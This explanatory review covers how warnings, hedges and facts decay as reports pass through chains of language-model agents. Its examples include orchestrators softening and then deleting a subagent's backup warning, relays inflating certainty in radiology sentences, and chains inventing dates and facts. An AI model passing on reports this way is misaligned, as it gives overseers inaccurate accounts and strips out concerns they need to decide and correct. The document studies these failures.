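# How information is lost as it passes through chains of language model agents

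## Agent chains, concerns and how loss is measured

A language model agent is a language model given a role, instructions and often tools, such as file search or code execution, that let it act as well as write messages. Developers now split large jobs among several agents. An *orchestrator* assigns work to other agents, called *subagents*, and combines their reports. An orchestrator can itself report to another orchestrator, so reports often travel along a *chain*, in which each agent receives the text the previous one wrote. Each step, in which an agent reads a message and writes the next, is a *hop*. An agent that passes on a message it did not originate is a *relay*.

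The chain usually ends with a person who reads only the last message, and some facts are lost before that point. Losing a *concern*, a report that something may be wrong, is especially harmful to anyone who relies on the system. A concern consists of a claim, a degree of certainty, a source and often a request for action. *Hedges*, such as "likely" or "not verified", express the degree of certainty. A hedge is usually only a word or two, and the sentence still reads correctly without it.

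### Why a relay reads only the last message

An orchestrator could read everything that its subagents read, but developers choose to prevent this, mostly because reading is expensive. A model's *context window* is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its programming tool, explains that every file and half-finished thought stays in that window, slowing replies and raising the cost. A subagent therefore gets its own window. It can open dozens of files there, and only its final message returns to the agent that called it, according to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's manual for developers who build their own agents. Using subagents also lets developers run several at once, give each one specialist instructions that would clutter the orchestrator's window, and allow a reviewer to read files without letting it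 change them.

The narrowing happens in both directions. A subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation and knows the task only from the orchestrator's prompt and some standing project files. If the prompt leaves out why a backup matters, the subagent has to guess. The exception is a *fork*, which begins with a copy of the whole conversation. Anthropic warns that when the subagent reports back, the orchestrator may summarise the report in its own reply unless the developer instructs it to keep the wording.

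An ordinary set-up can produce a chain of several hops. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, subagents in Claude Code can start further subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation. A finding at the fifth level passes through four other subagents and the main agent before any human reads it. The original evidence is not lost, because Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in a file for thirty days by default, and an orchestrator can resume most finished subagents and question them. But someone has to notice that there is something to ask about, and they may read only the last message.

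### A backup that is probably incomplete

The parts of a concern are easier to follow in an example. Suppose a company is moving its order records to a new database. A subagent checks the backup that the company would use to restore its records if the move went wrong. The subagent reports to one orchestrator, which reports to a second, which writes to the person in charge.

The subagent notices that the backup log stops before the last table. It writes: "The backup is probably incomplete, but this is not yet verified. The backup log stops before the last table. Please let a person decide whether the migration goes ahead."

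The first orchestrator also has favorable reports from two other subagents, and it combines all three: "Schema and permission checks passed. The backup may have some gaps, so verify it when convenient. Otherwise ready to migrate." The second orchestrator shortens this to a status line: "Preparation for the migration is finished. Schema, permissions and backup reviewed. Ready to start."

| Part of the concern | Subagent | First orchestrator | Second orchestrator |
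| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claim | the backup is incomplete | the backup has some gaps | gone |
| Degree of certainty | "probably", "not yet verified" | "may" | gone |
| Source | the subagent, from the backup log | gone | gone |
| Request | a person decides before the migration | verify when convenient | gone |

The requirement to wait for someone before starting the migration has been lost, even though almost nothing in either rewrite is plainly false. An agent did review the backup, for example. The loss is easy to miss at the first hop because the word "backup" is still there, with a hedge next to it.

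A relay can also drop some parts of a concern and keep others. If it drops only the hedges, the message becomes "The backup is incomplete", which overstates the evidence. The person may then cancel a migration over a fault that no one has confirmed. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) call this certainty inflation in *Lost Before Translation*. One of their test texts contains a councilman's view that a budget is "likely to increase", which can become a flat assertion by the end of a chain. If the relay instead drops the source, the person has no log to check the concern against.

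Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that the degree of certainty is easily lost because of the form of the handoff. An agent that is sure and one that nearly chose the opposite may both produce the same search query, command or form entry. The next agent receives the decision without the uncertainty behind it, and a tidy format makes the decision look checked, as when an orchestrator enters "yes" in a field called "backup reviewed". They argue that adding a confidence score is of limited help because a single number can flag a risk without giving its cause. Still, in their tests, agents that received some signal of uncertainty were less overconfident than agents that did not, across every model they tried. They prefer to pass along part of the model's internal state instead of relying on text. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, points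 out that all such schemes require access to the inside of every model in the chain, which companies that combine several vendors' models do not have. Most chains can therefore pass on uncertainty only in words.

### Three places of loss

Whatever caused the warning to go missing, the person sees the same result: the migration ran and the backup was bad. But the concern can disappear in three different places, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

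An agent that finds a problem may never report it, as when the subagent sees the truncated log but reports only that the backup file exists. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separates two possible causes: the writer never worked out what was wrong, or it did and left it out. On real tasks an observer cannot tell which, because nobody can see what the writer knew. Liu built 56 small artificial worlds whose hidden rules form a list of 323 facts, so that a researcher can check any note against the truth. Each world comes with a designer's note of at most 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with that note and in 0.6% without it. The character limit therefore does not explain why an agent with the same 300 characters leaves a rule out.

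A relay may drop the concern or change it, as both orchestrators do in the example. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes experiments on human retelling that ask whether content disappears when a person pays attention to it, recalls it, or chooses what to pass on. Memory plays a large part in human retelling, but a relay agent normally still has the message in its context window while it writes, so selection is a more likely cause of loss than forgetting.

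The receiver can also get the concern intact and not act on it. The second orchestrator could read "probably incomplete, not yet verified" in full and start the migration anyway. Accurate relaying would not prevent this. Failure taxonomies have separate names for the failures at each end of the chain, *information withholding* when the finder does not report a concern and *ignored input* when the receiver does not act on it.

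### Serial reproduction in people

The method for studying the middle of the chain comes from Bartlett (1932), whose *Remembering* introduced serial reproduction, in which one person's version of a story or drawing becomes the next person's original, to study how changes made by many individuals add up. In the 1940s Gordon Allport and Leo Postman measured the loss in *The Basic Psychology of Rumor* (reprinted 1960). Someone described a picture in about twenty details to a volunteer who could not see it, the volunteer told another, and so on through six or seven people. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, most steeply at the start, while the last versions hardly changed. Allport and Postman named three tendencies: *levelling*, by which the report gets shorter, *sharpening*, by which the few surviving details gain prominence, and *assimilation*, by which the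 report drifts towards what the tellers expect. In one picture a Red Cross truck was full of explosives, but volunteers ordinarily reported that it carried medical supplies. A chain of agents could lose a warning in the same way. But outside the laboratory, Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour among people going about their lives and found no distortion. Allport and Postman had conceded that their volunteers, unlike people in ordinary life, could not question the person before them. That may explain some of the difference, and it matters here because experiments with language models usually keep the same restriction.

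### Measures of loss

In a *telephone-game experiment* with language models, also called a transmission chain, agents replace the human volunteers. Ghafouri and Ferrara write the chain as a series of texts s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_N, where s₀ is the original and N is the number of hops. Each new text depends on the previous text, a fixed instruction and some randomness in how the model picks its words. The agents keep no memory between steps, so once a text loses a piece of information, later agents can recover it only by guessing. Researchers then compare a later text with s₀, using several methods that can give very different results.

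The most direct method is to list the elements of the original and count how many remain. Ghafouri and Ferrara listed 26 in an invented news article about library renovations, including the city's name and a 6–3 council vote. Counting requires judgement. In the backup example, a generous counter finds three of the four parts after the first orchestrator's rewrite: a claim, a hedge and something like a request. A strict counter, who wants the original certainty and the original request, may find none. The score also depends on which elements are listed. Only two of the 26 in the library article are hedges, so losing both would lower a chain's score by less than eight percentage points.

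Counts of this kind yield three quantities. *Retention* is the share of the original elements still present after a given number of hops. The *half-life* of an element is the number of hops after which it survives in only half of the chains. *Survival probability* is the chance that a concern is still present and recognisable after a given number of hops, and the formulas for added relays use this quantity. A concern can have a low survival probability even when retention is high. For example, if a report has ten elements and every chain keeps all of them except the warning, retention is 90% and the warning's survival probability is zero.

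Researchers can also measure loss by having a reader answer questions about the relayed message. Zeng generated task briefs with twelve facts each and had agents pass them along for six hops. After every hop, a strong model answered twelve questions from the current message alone, and a program compared its answers with the truth. The same model did the reading in every condition so that a reader's errors would not be mistaken for losses in the relay. For the backup, the questions might include "Is the backup complete?" and "Who decides whether the migration goes ahead?" A reader given only the second orchestrator's status line might answer "yes" to the first and leave the second blank. The false "yes" and the blank are different failures, and Liu distinguishes them by letting the reader answer "the note does not say" and grading each fact as right, wrong or absent. The method's weakness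 is that it tests only what somebody thought to ask. Zeng's facts concern people's roles, quantities, deadlines, dependencies and prohibitions, so a relay that stripped out every "probably" could still get a perfect score.

Measuring word overlap takes less work because it needs no reader. A program checks how much of the original wording reappears. If "The backup is probably incomplete and not yet verified" is passed on with "incomplete" changed to "complete", eight of the nine words survive but the warning is reversed. If the sentence is rewritten as "Some tables seem to be missing from the dump; nobody has checked", only "the" survives but the warning is intact. Both errors occur in practice. When Zeng applied word matching and the fixed reader to the same messages, matching gave a score 8.3 points lower for a strong relay that wrote in a compact list format, because the relay had reworded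 facts without losing them. With a much weaker relay, matching gave a higher score than the reader in three of the five formats Zeng tested. This is consistent with messages that keep the right names and numbers but attach them to the wrong things.

Similarity of meaning is supposed to fix the problem of rewording. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content get similar lists. It then compares the lists, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

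similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A warning can vanish from a report without much effect on the similarity score. In a simplified embedding with only two entries, one for the migration and one for the warning, the original report might be (3, 1). Deleting the warning makes it (3, 0), and the similarity between the two is 9 / (√10 × 3), or about 0.95. Real embeddings have far more entries and do not separate content so neatly, but a short warning in a long report still contributes little to the direction of the whole embedding. The score is least sensitive to the loss of negation and hedging, because "complete" and "probably incomplete" are about the same subject.

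Ghafouri and Ferrara measured both similarity and loss of detail in the library article. After 100 hops, the similarity to the original was still about 0.78, but the text had shrunk from 195 words to about 50 and only 34% of the listed elements remained. Hedges had a half-life of one hop. The similarity score mostly measures topic, and the final texts were still about a city renovating its libraries.

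## The first telephone-game experiments with language models

Soon after chat models became widely available, researchers began using them in place of Allport and Postman's volunteers. Early studies took from psychology the question of which kinds of content survive retelling. People pass on negative information more readily than positive, and details that fit a stereotype more readily than details that clash with it. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield reported in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* that language models summarising the same stories show many of the same preferences. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* also describes this pattern. If models favour negative information, a warning might survive better than the neutral text around it. Later experiments gave less reason to expect this, at least where agents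 had some freedom to rewrite.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, adapted the rumour experiment directly. They had a chain of 15 agents, all running the same model, retell a short story from one to the next, with prompts that pushed the agents to paraphrase instead of copying. They ran each of ten stories ten times and compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They checked the retellings for distortion using human judges, a panel of language models and a similarity score with a cut-off of 0.74.

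With GPT-3.5, the similarity score flagged 76% of retellings as distorted, the human judges flagged 46%, and the language-model judges flagged 37%. With GPT-4, the score flagged none and the language-model judges almost none, but the human judges found that about one retelling in ten no longer carried the same information. The messages also tended to get longer, whereas Allport and Postman's got shorter.

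### Where fifty rewrites lead

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran longer chains to see where the text would end up. Each chain had 50 hops, and its agents normally all had the same model and instruction. "Rephrase" agents were told to reword the text without changing its meaning, "take inspiration" agents to write a new text inspired by the one they received, and "continue" agents to write what came next.

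The experiment started five chains from each of 20 human-written texts (news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments) for every pairing of model and instruction, making 1,800 chains in total. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral. After every hop, programs scored the text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. None of these scores measures whether the text is still true to the original.

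Perez and colleagues were looking for *attractors*. An attractor is a state towards which texts drift from different starting points. If an angry comment and a glowing news item both come out mildly cheerful after many retellings, mild cheerfulness is the attractor. To estimate one, they took the 100 chains for a given model and instruction and fitted a straight line that predicts a chain's final score from its initial score:

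final = I + s × initial

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is 1 and I is 0, texts end on average where they began. If s is 0, the line predicts the same final score for every text, whatever its start. In between, there is one initial score that the line leaves unchanged, and this is the attractor's *position*:

position = I / (1 − s)

The attractor's *strength* is 1 − s, the share of the distance to that position that a text covers in 50 hops.

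Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. The position is then 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the strength is 0.6. After 50 hops, a grim text that starts at −0.8 ends at −0.02, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.66. Another 50 hops would bring them to about 0.29 and 0.56, making the grim text mildly positive. The gap between them shrinks from 1.7 to 0.68 and then to 0.27.

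Under this definition, any slope between −1 and 1 produces an attractor, so finding one for every combination of model, instruction and property is not very informative. The attractors' strengths are more informative. The method also assumes that a second run of 50 hops would behave like the first. As a check, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to only the first ten hops, and by hop 50 the texts had moved in the predicted direction.

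Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. Attractor strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for "continue" than for "rephrase" (95% credible interval), with "take inspiration" in between. Some of this difference comes from the task itself, because a "continue" agent outputs only its new text, so the original can drop out of the chain at the first hop. But Perez and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with the smaller Llama, varying only how much change the instruction allowed, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again produced stronger attractors, for every property except length.

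Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell close to zero. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, the smaller Llama and Mixtral, so texts passed through them kept more of their original character.

Positivity is probably the most relevant of the four scores when the message is a warning. "Rephrase" chains largely preserved the spread of positive and negative texts. The two looser instructions had significantly more positive attractors, so a chain with more freedom to change the text may make bad news sound better even if no agent has a reason to hide anything.

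One of the starting texts was a furious comment in which a Vietnam veteran told someone that they were no friend, quoted their sneers about combat service and demanded an apology. After 50 hops with GPT-3.5, the "continue" chain had turned it into a tribute to a dead friend, and the "take inspiration" chain into an essay on authentic relationships. The "rephrase" chain did much better, and its last text still complained of a false accusation and disrespectful remarks about Vietnam. But it had lost the quotations, so a reader could no longer judge how bad the remarks had been, and the writer was now ending a friendship that the original said did not exist. If an agent chain passed on a complaint this way, the person at the end would get the gist without the quotations that supported it.

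Perez and colleagues also found that results after one hop poorly predict results after many. On one text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama's after the first hop, but by the ninth the Llama chains were much less toxic. A developer who chose a model for a chain by testing single rewrites could therefore choose the wrong one. The problem was milder for the "rephrase" task, where later texts more often resembled those after one hop.

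### A hundred rounds of translation

A text can keep its tone and length while its facts change. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested for such changes by having models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. Each round trip takes at least two hops, so the chains were at least 200 hops long. They drew 150 documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024). They mainly used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

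Their measure of factuality, FActScore, splits a text into small statements. A judge model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checks each statement against the original, and the score is the share that the original supports. This detects altered and invented facts but not omissions, so a relay that deleted the backup warning and copied everything else would score a perfect 1. Mohamed and colleagues also computed five relevance scores. Most of these compare wording, so they would register the deletion, but they also tend to penalize harmless rewording.

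In one example, Llama repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver is fined because a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the story is nearly intact. By the tenth, a bus has been fined $50,000 over a fallen rock, so the car's value has become the amount of the fine. By the fiftieth, the same number has become compensation paid to the bus, and the story includes an explosion.

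The language in the middle made a large difference. For the news articles, the average gradients of the factuality score, which show how fast it fell from round to round, were:

| Language in the middle | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| :- | :- | :- |
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

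These figures are useful for ranking the languages, but multiplying them by the number of rounds does not give a valid total loss. At 0.038 per round, a hundred rounds would lower the score by 3.8, but the score cannot exceed 1.

Mohamed and colleagues expected languages that resemble English to lose less, and French, German and Dutch did. A shared alphabet cannot be the whole explanation, because Vietnamese also uses Latin letters and lost far more than French. They also suggested that models distort more in languages that were less common in their training data, which fits the Vietnamese result better. It would also explain why the two models differ so much on the same language. Deployed agents mostly write to each other in one language, so the closest parallel would be a chain passing on text about a subject that was rare in the models' training data. This is a guess, since none of the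 documents came from a specialised field.

Chains that passed through several languages lost nearly all their factual accuracy, and more than nine-tenths of that loss came in the first ten of 100 rounds. The original text would score 1 for factuality. With French and Thai in every round and a random choice of Llama or Mistral for each translation, the score was 0.063 after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German lowered that to 0.054, while adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, to the French and Thai chains raised it to 0.075. After 100 rounds, all three set-ups scored 0.04.

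The score may have been lower with four intermediate languages than with two because of the extra translations rather than the variety of languages. Ten rounds meant 30 translations with two intermediate languages and 50 with four. The evidence on mixing models is also weaker than it first looks. On factuality, a mixed chain did about as badly as its weaker model. When Llama and Mistral shared the work through French, the factuality gradient was −0.007, the same as for Mistral alone, although relevance scores fell further than for either model alone. Through Thai, the gradient was −0.035, between Llama's figure and Mistral's but close to Mistral's.

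Rephrasing text in the same language also lost information. Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase 30 of the news articles in English, with an instruction to preserve all the meaning. Similarity to the original wording and factuality both declined, and factuality was still falling after 100 rewrites.

Two changes reduced the loss. One was lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In translations through French with Llama, factuality fell most steeply at a temperature of 1. Near zero, it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A plausible reason is that a model with almost no randomness gives the same output for the same input. Once a round trip returns a text unchanged, every later one will too, though the information already lost is not recovered.

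In one of these articles, UEFA, European football's governing body, fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 rounds near zero temperature, the sentence still had this meaning. In the version at 0.75, the associations faced sanctions because their anthems were offensive. In the version at 1, the sanctions were over unspecified "incidents" before the match, which is accurate but omits the booing, the one detail that explains the story. Perez and colleagues saw a similar effect with the smaller Llama, where raising the temperature strengthened the attractors for "rephrase" and "take inspiration".

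The other change Mohamed and colleagues tested was a stricter prompt. They compared a bare request to translate with their usual prompt, which asked the model to preserve all the meaning, and with a longer one that forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail. Stricter prompts preserved both factuality and relevance better. They plotted the difference but gave no figures, and as with temperature, the test covered only one model and 30 articles.

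### How much the instruction matters

If a prompt can change how much information is lost, a low loss may reflect the prompt as much as the model. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to the field of research that uses language models to simulate human societies. PIMMUR is an acronym for six conditions they think such simulations should meet. One of them, minimal control, is that the instructions should not steer agents towards the result.

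Zhou and colleagues reran the 15-agent rumour chain because its original prompt had told agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". They used GPT-3.5 and ran 20 texts five times under each of three instructions, which gave 100 chains per instruction. The first instruction kept the request for accuracy, the second dropped it, and the third was to pass the message on "as inaccurately as possible". After each hop, they measured similarity to the original message. Messages strayed further from the original under the second and third instructions than under the first. They conclude that agents corrupt messages by default more than earlier work had assumed.

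So the request for accuracy helped, but it was far from sufficient. In the original experiment, GPT-3.5 received the same request, and human judges still found that it distorted close to half of its messages, compared with about a tenth for GPT-4. The good record that Zhou and colleagues set out to challenge was GPT-4's, and they did not rerun that model. Their similarity measure also cannot distinguish embellishment from omission, because both lower the score, and the agents in the original experiment tended to add material.

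The accuracy request is a flaw in a simulation of human gossip, because nobody gives gossips that instruction. In a chain of agents at work, though, the prompt is part of the system, and a developer would want to know how much one sentence about accuracy helps. Zhou and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they exempt studies meant only to show how a given collective of machines behaves.

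They also fault Perez and colleagues, among others, for having agents paraphrase without memory, when people absorb a message and later retell it in their own way. This objection, too, is weaker for agents at work, because an agent that starts with an empty context window and a message to pass on is much closer to the memoryless agents in these experiments than to a person.

A harder problem is that models may recognise the game. Zhou and colleagues showed models the instructions from 32 simulation papers, and GPT-4o and Qwen-3 each identified what the experiment was about in 53.1% of cases. A model that recognises telephone may relay the message more carefully than it would a routine status report, or it may garble the message because players usually do.

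### Rewriting and reporting

The comparisons in these experiments are more useful to someone building an agent chain than the absolute figures. Tighter instructions reduced drift in all three experiments that varied them, though their tasks and measures differed. Lower temperature helped in both experiments that tested it, and the choice of model mattered in every experiment. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and many were small even then, so the amounts of information they lost are a poor guide to how much current models lose.

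Reporting also differs from translating or rephrasing. A translator has to account for every sentence, while an orchestrator is supposed to leave things out because its reader wants to know what to do and has no time for the full record. In the backup example, the warning lost most of its force when the first orchestrator merged it with two favourable reports. None of these experiments includes a merge, so they may understate the loss at an ordinary reporting step. The results for the looser instructions probably overstate the loss, because a sensible developer wouldn't tell a relay to take inspiration from an incident report.

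Most of these chains also ran for 50 hops or more, while Claude Code allows five levels of subagents. The experiments are least informative about the first few hops, which are the ones that matter at work. Perez and colleagues compared one hop with many using a statistical test whose baseline is the text after the first hop, so the test cannot detect damage done at that hop. Mohamed and colleagues first report factuality scores for their multi-language chains after at least 30 translations.

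The early studies also did not test whether a concern planted in the text reached the end with its certainty, source and request intact. Ghafouri and Ferrara came closer by following hedges and individual facts through 100 hops. Other researchers have since tested relays whose only job is to pass on every fact.

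## Which parts of a message survive many retellings

A chain can change a message's tone but preserve its warning, or the reverse, so researchers have to track the parts of a message separately. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked facts, certainty, disagreement, arguments and emotion. All their chains used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash at a temperature of 1 and ran for 100 hops, with 100 separate runs for each starting text. Every agent received the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." After the hundredth hop, one more agent rewrote the message for a human reader.

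The word "important" in the instruction means each relay has to select what to keep, so the experiment is closer to ordinary reporting than one in which relays rephrase or translate the message. A relay that drops a detail may therefore be following its instruction.

### Names, numbers and a dissenting councilman

The library article lost most of its 26 listed elements in the first 20 hops, and after that the count stayed at about nine. Some kinds of element did far better than others:

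| Kind of element (number in the article) | Still present after 100 hops | Half-life in hops |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Place (1) | 100% | over 100 |
| Organisation (1) | 50% | over 100 |
| Money (1), quantities (3) | over 50% | over 100 |
| Dates (4) | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count (1) | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People's names (3) | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages (4), quotations (2), duration (1) | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
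| Claims (3), hedges (2) | under 25% | 1 |

This ranking, with places at the top and doubts at the bottom, seems to reflect how central each detail was to the story rather than its type. The only place is Riverside, the city the story is about, and the only sum of money is the $4.7 million in its first sentence. A place name in a passing remark might vanish quickly. The final version that Ghafouri and Ferrara print supports this reading, because it keeps the 62% of residents who support the renovation but drops the 27% who oppose it and the 11% who are undecided, although all three percentages come from the same sentence. A warning that appears as an aside in a report about something else may therefore be lost.

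The result for hedges is based on two phrases, "likely to increase" (about the budget) and "acknowledged concerns". The second reports that the mayor admitted to some worries and is barely a hedge. Ghafouri and Ferrara also do not explain how they decided whether an element was still present. If they looked for the original wording, they would have counted a relay that changed "likely" to "probably" as losing the hedge.

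The final version warns of "a high probability of schedule delays" and possible budget overruns "of up to 40%". In the original, Robert Tran, a councilman who had voted against the project, thought the timeline unrealistic and the budget likely to grow. The 40% was how far a parks project had overrun in 2019. The final version leaves Tran out and presents his opinion as a fact about the project and the past overrun as the upper limit of a forecast. A reader who wanted to check the 40% would not know whom to ask, and would look for support for a forecast instead of records of the 2019 project.

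The same text also gives January 2024 as the project's start date, though that year appears nowhere in the original. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression without substitution, since the text shrank to about a quarter of its length while staying on topic. That describes the average fairly, but this version contains two false facts as well as omitting true ones. Another of their starting texts was a plain 37-word announcement that the writer was leaving a job on 15 March and moving to Seattle. The printed result is longer than the original and turns 15 March into the start date of the new job. It also invents three areas where the person is looking for housing and a requirement that a light rail station be nearby.

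Rewriting the last message for a human reader barely changed the number of surviving elements in the library article, which went from 8.7 to 8.8.

### Doubtful texts get firmer and confident ones softer

Hedges can disappear without the message sounding more certain overall, because a relay may add hedges of its own. To test this, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly sure. They scored each text from 0 (no confidence expressed) to 10 (absolute certainty). The initial scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 hops, the texts' average scores were all around 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. Scores for the four most hedged texts rose by 0.51 to 1.78 points, while those for the five most assertive fell by 1.29 to 2.60.

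This matters for warnings because a warning's strength should help the reader decide what to do. Suppose one subagent writes, "The backup might be incomplete, but I have not looked closely", which scores 2.4. On another day, a subagent tries to restore the backup, fails, and writes, "The backup is incomplete. Do not start the migration", which scores 7.2. If the two messages shifted by the largest amounts in the experiment, they would end at about 4.2 and 4.6. The gap between them would shrink from 4.8 points to 0.4, and both might read, "The backup may have some gaps."

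Because both warnings drift to the middle, the person at the end cannot tell which one was originally tentative and which was urgent. The tentative warning is now slightly overstated, which will probably lead only to an unnecessary check. But if the urgent warning is toned down, the person may start the migration with no way to recover the order records.

A well-founded urgent warning might not soften this much. The assertive sweetener texts made exaggerated claims. The strongest called weight loss a "mathematical fact" and doubt about it "pure delusion", which any sensible editor would tone down, but a message that reports a failed restore has evidence behind it. The scale also measures how confident the wording is, not whether a request to stop survives, and the experiment included no instructions for relays to pass on.

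Texts that end with similar confidence scores can still make different claims. One of the most assertive texts ended as a bland statement that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight. One of the most hedged texts began by calling any link between sweeteners and weight speculative. Its printed final version refers to "recent research" and explains that people who save calories this way typically make up for them by eating more later in the day, where the original had said only that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The text went from saying that the effect was unknown to suggesting that sweeteners probably work less well than people hope. A concern could change in the same way, from "nobody has checked the backup" to "checks suggest the backup is mostly fine".

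### The first five rewrites

Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the certainty of their texts only at every tenth hop, so they have no scores between the start and hop 10. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied the hops that working systems use. They had five models paraphrase 397 sentences from scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each paraphrase with its source, without being told which was which, and judged whether one expressed more certainty. Its judgements matched the consensus of human raters better than the average single rater's did.

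A single paraphrase changed the expressed certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. One radiologist had written that a widened space behind the breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease, among other possibilities, but the small model Qwen3-8B attributed it to the disease outright. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might begin treating a condition that the radiologist had listed only as a possibility.

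Belem and colleagues then had each model rewrite its own output until it had made five paraphrases. For the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came at the first rewrite. For the radiology sentences, the shift toward greater certainty kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed flat, below 15% for four of the five models. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many uncertainty markers per hundred words, so there was more left to remove at each step, though Belem and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this explains the difference.

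Ghafouri and Ferrara found that both confident and doubtful text moved towards the middle, while most of the models in the newer study made text more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting texts. Real scientists and radiologists rarely write that something is a mathematical fact, so their sentences contain little overstatement to remove. When Belem and colleagues sorted the scientific sentences by initial certainty, four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the doubtful ones more certain and 20% to 50% of the confident ones less certain. This is also movement from both sides, but with a real tendency towards greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made about a fifth of the already confident scientific sentences even more confident.

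Belem and colleagues asked the models what they believed about each scientific claim and found no meaningful relation between the answers and the changes in certainty. This suggests that models do not pull each claim towards their own opinion of it, although that would explain why ten texts about sweeteners ended with the same moderate confidence, since the evidence on sweeteners is mixed.

Their results also complicate the advice to lower the temperature. When randomness was removed altogether, every model changed the certainty of more sentences, mostly by making them sound more certain. In the translation and rephrasing experiments of Mohamed and colleagues and of Perez and colleagues, by contrast, less randomness meant less drift. A developer who sets the temperature to zero to preserve facts may therefore lose some of the hedges. Perhaps the firmer wording is usually the model's most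 probable choice, and a little randomness sometimes leads it to keep the hedge.

Larger models helped with only some tasks. When models rewrote a finding as news, the share of sentences with altered certainty fell from 75% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% with Claude Opus 4.7. When they paraphrased radiology sentences, the share was 29% with Haiku and 27% with Opus.

### When people pass on a forecast

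People also lose this kind of information, and they lose it faster. In *Lost in Transmission*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2024) had 540 people listen to forecasts about house prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue, then record voice messages passing them on. Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a relayed message. The experimenters varied the original forecast's *level* (whether it predicted a rise or a fall) and its *reliability*, which they conveyed through words such as "definitely" and "possibly", statements of confidence and, in some recordings, the speaker's credentials and fluency. The people relaying the forecasts had a reason to be accurate, because they could win $20 if their message changed listeners' beliefs as much as the original did.

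To measure the loss, Graeber and colleagues compared how much listeners' beliefs differed between two versions of a forecast. Beliefs about the level differed by 1.37 standard deviations between a forecast of a rise and one of a fall when listeners heard the originals, and by 0.88 when they heard messages relayed once, a loss of about a third. Beliefs about reliability differed by 1.18 standard deviations between reliable and unreliable forecasts with the originals, and by 0.12 with the relayed messages, a loss of about 90%. As with the sweetener texts, reliable forecasts came to seem less reliable and unreliable ones more reliable.

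As a result, people who heard relayed versions responded equally to reliable and unreliable forecasts, whereas people who heard the originals changed their minds about twice as much in response to a reliable forecast as to an unreliable one.

The relayers remembered how reliable the original had been. When the experimenters asked them about it afterwards, they answered as accurately as people who had just heard the original. They also rated reliability as about as important to pass on as the level, and in a separate test most chose to have their bonus depend on conveying reliability. Yet between 55% and 70% of the recordings did not mention it. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, a revision of the same paper, add that lack of time was not the cause. Even the longest tenth of the messages, about as long as the originals, mentioned reliability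 less than 30% of the time. The researchers conclude that reliability did not come to mind while people were speaking.

When speakers saw a reminder in large red text on the recording page to convey both a forecast's level and its reliability, the loss of reliability information fell to 39%, from 65% among people who had the same payment scheme but no reminder. But the loss of level information rose from 40% to 53%.

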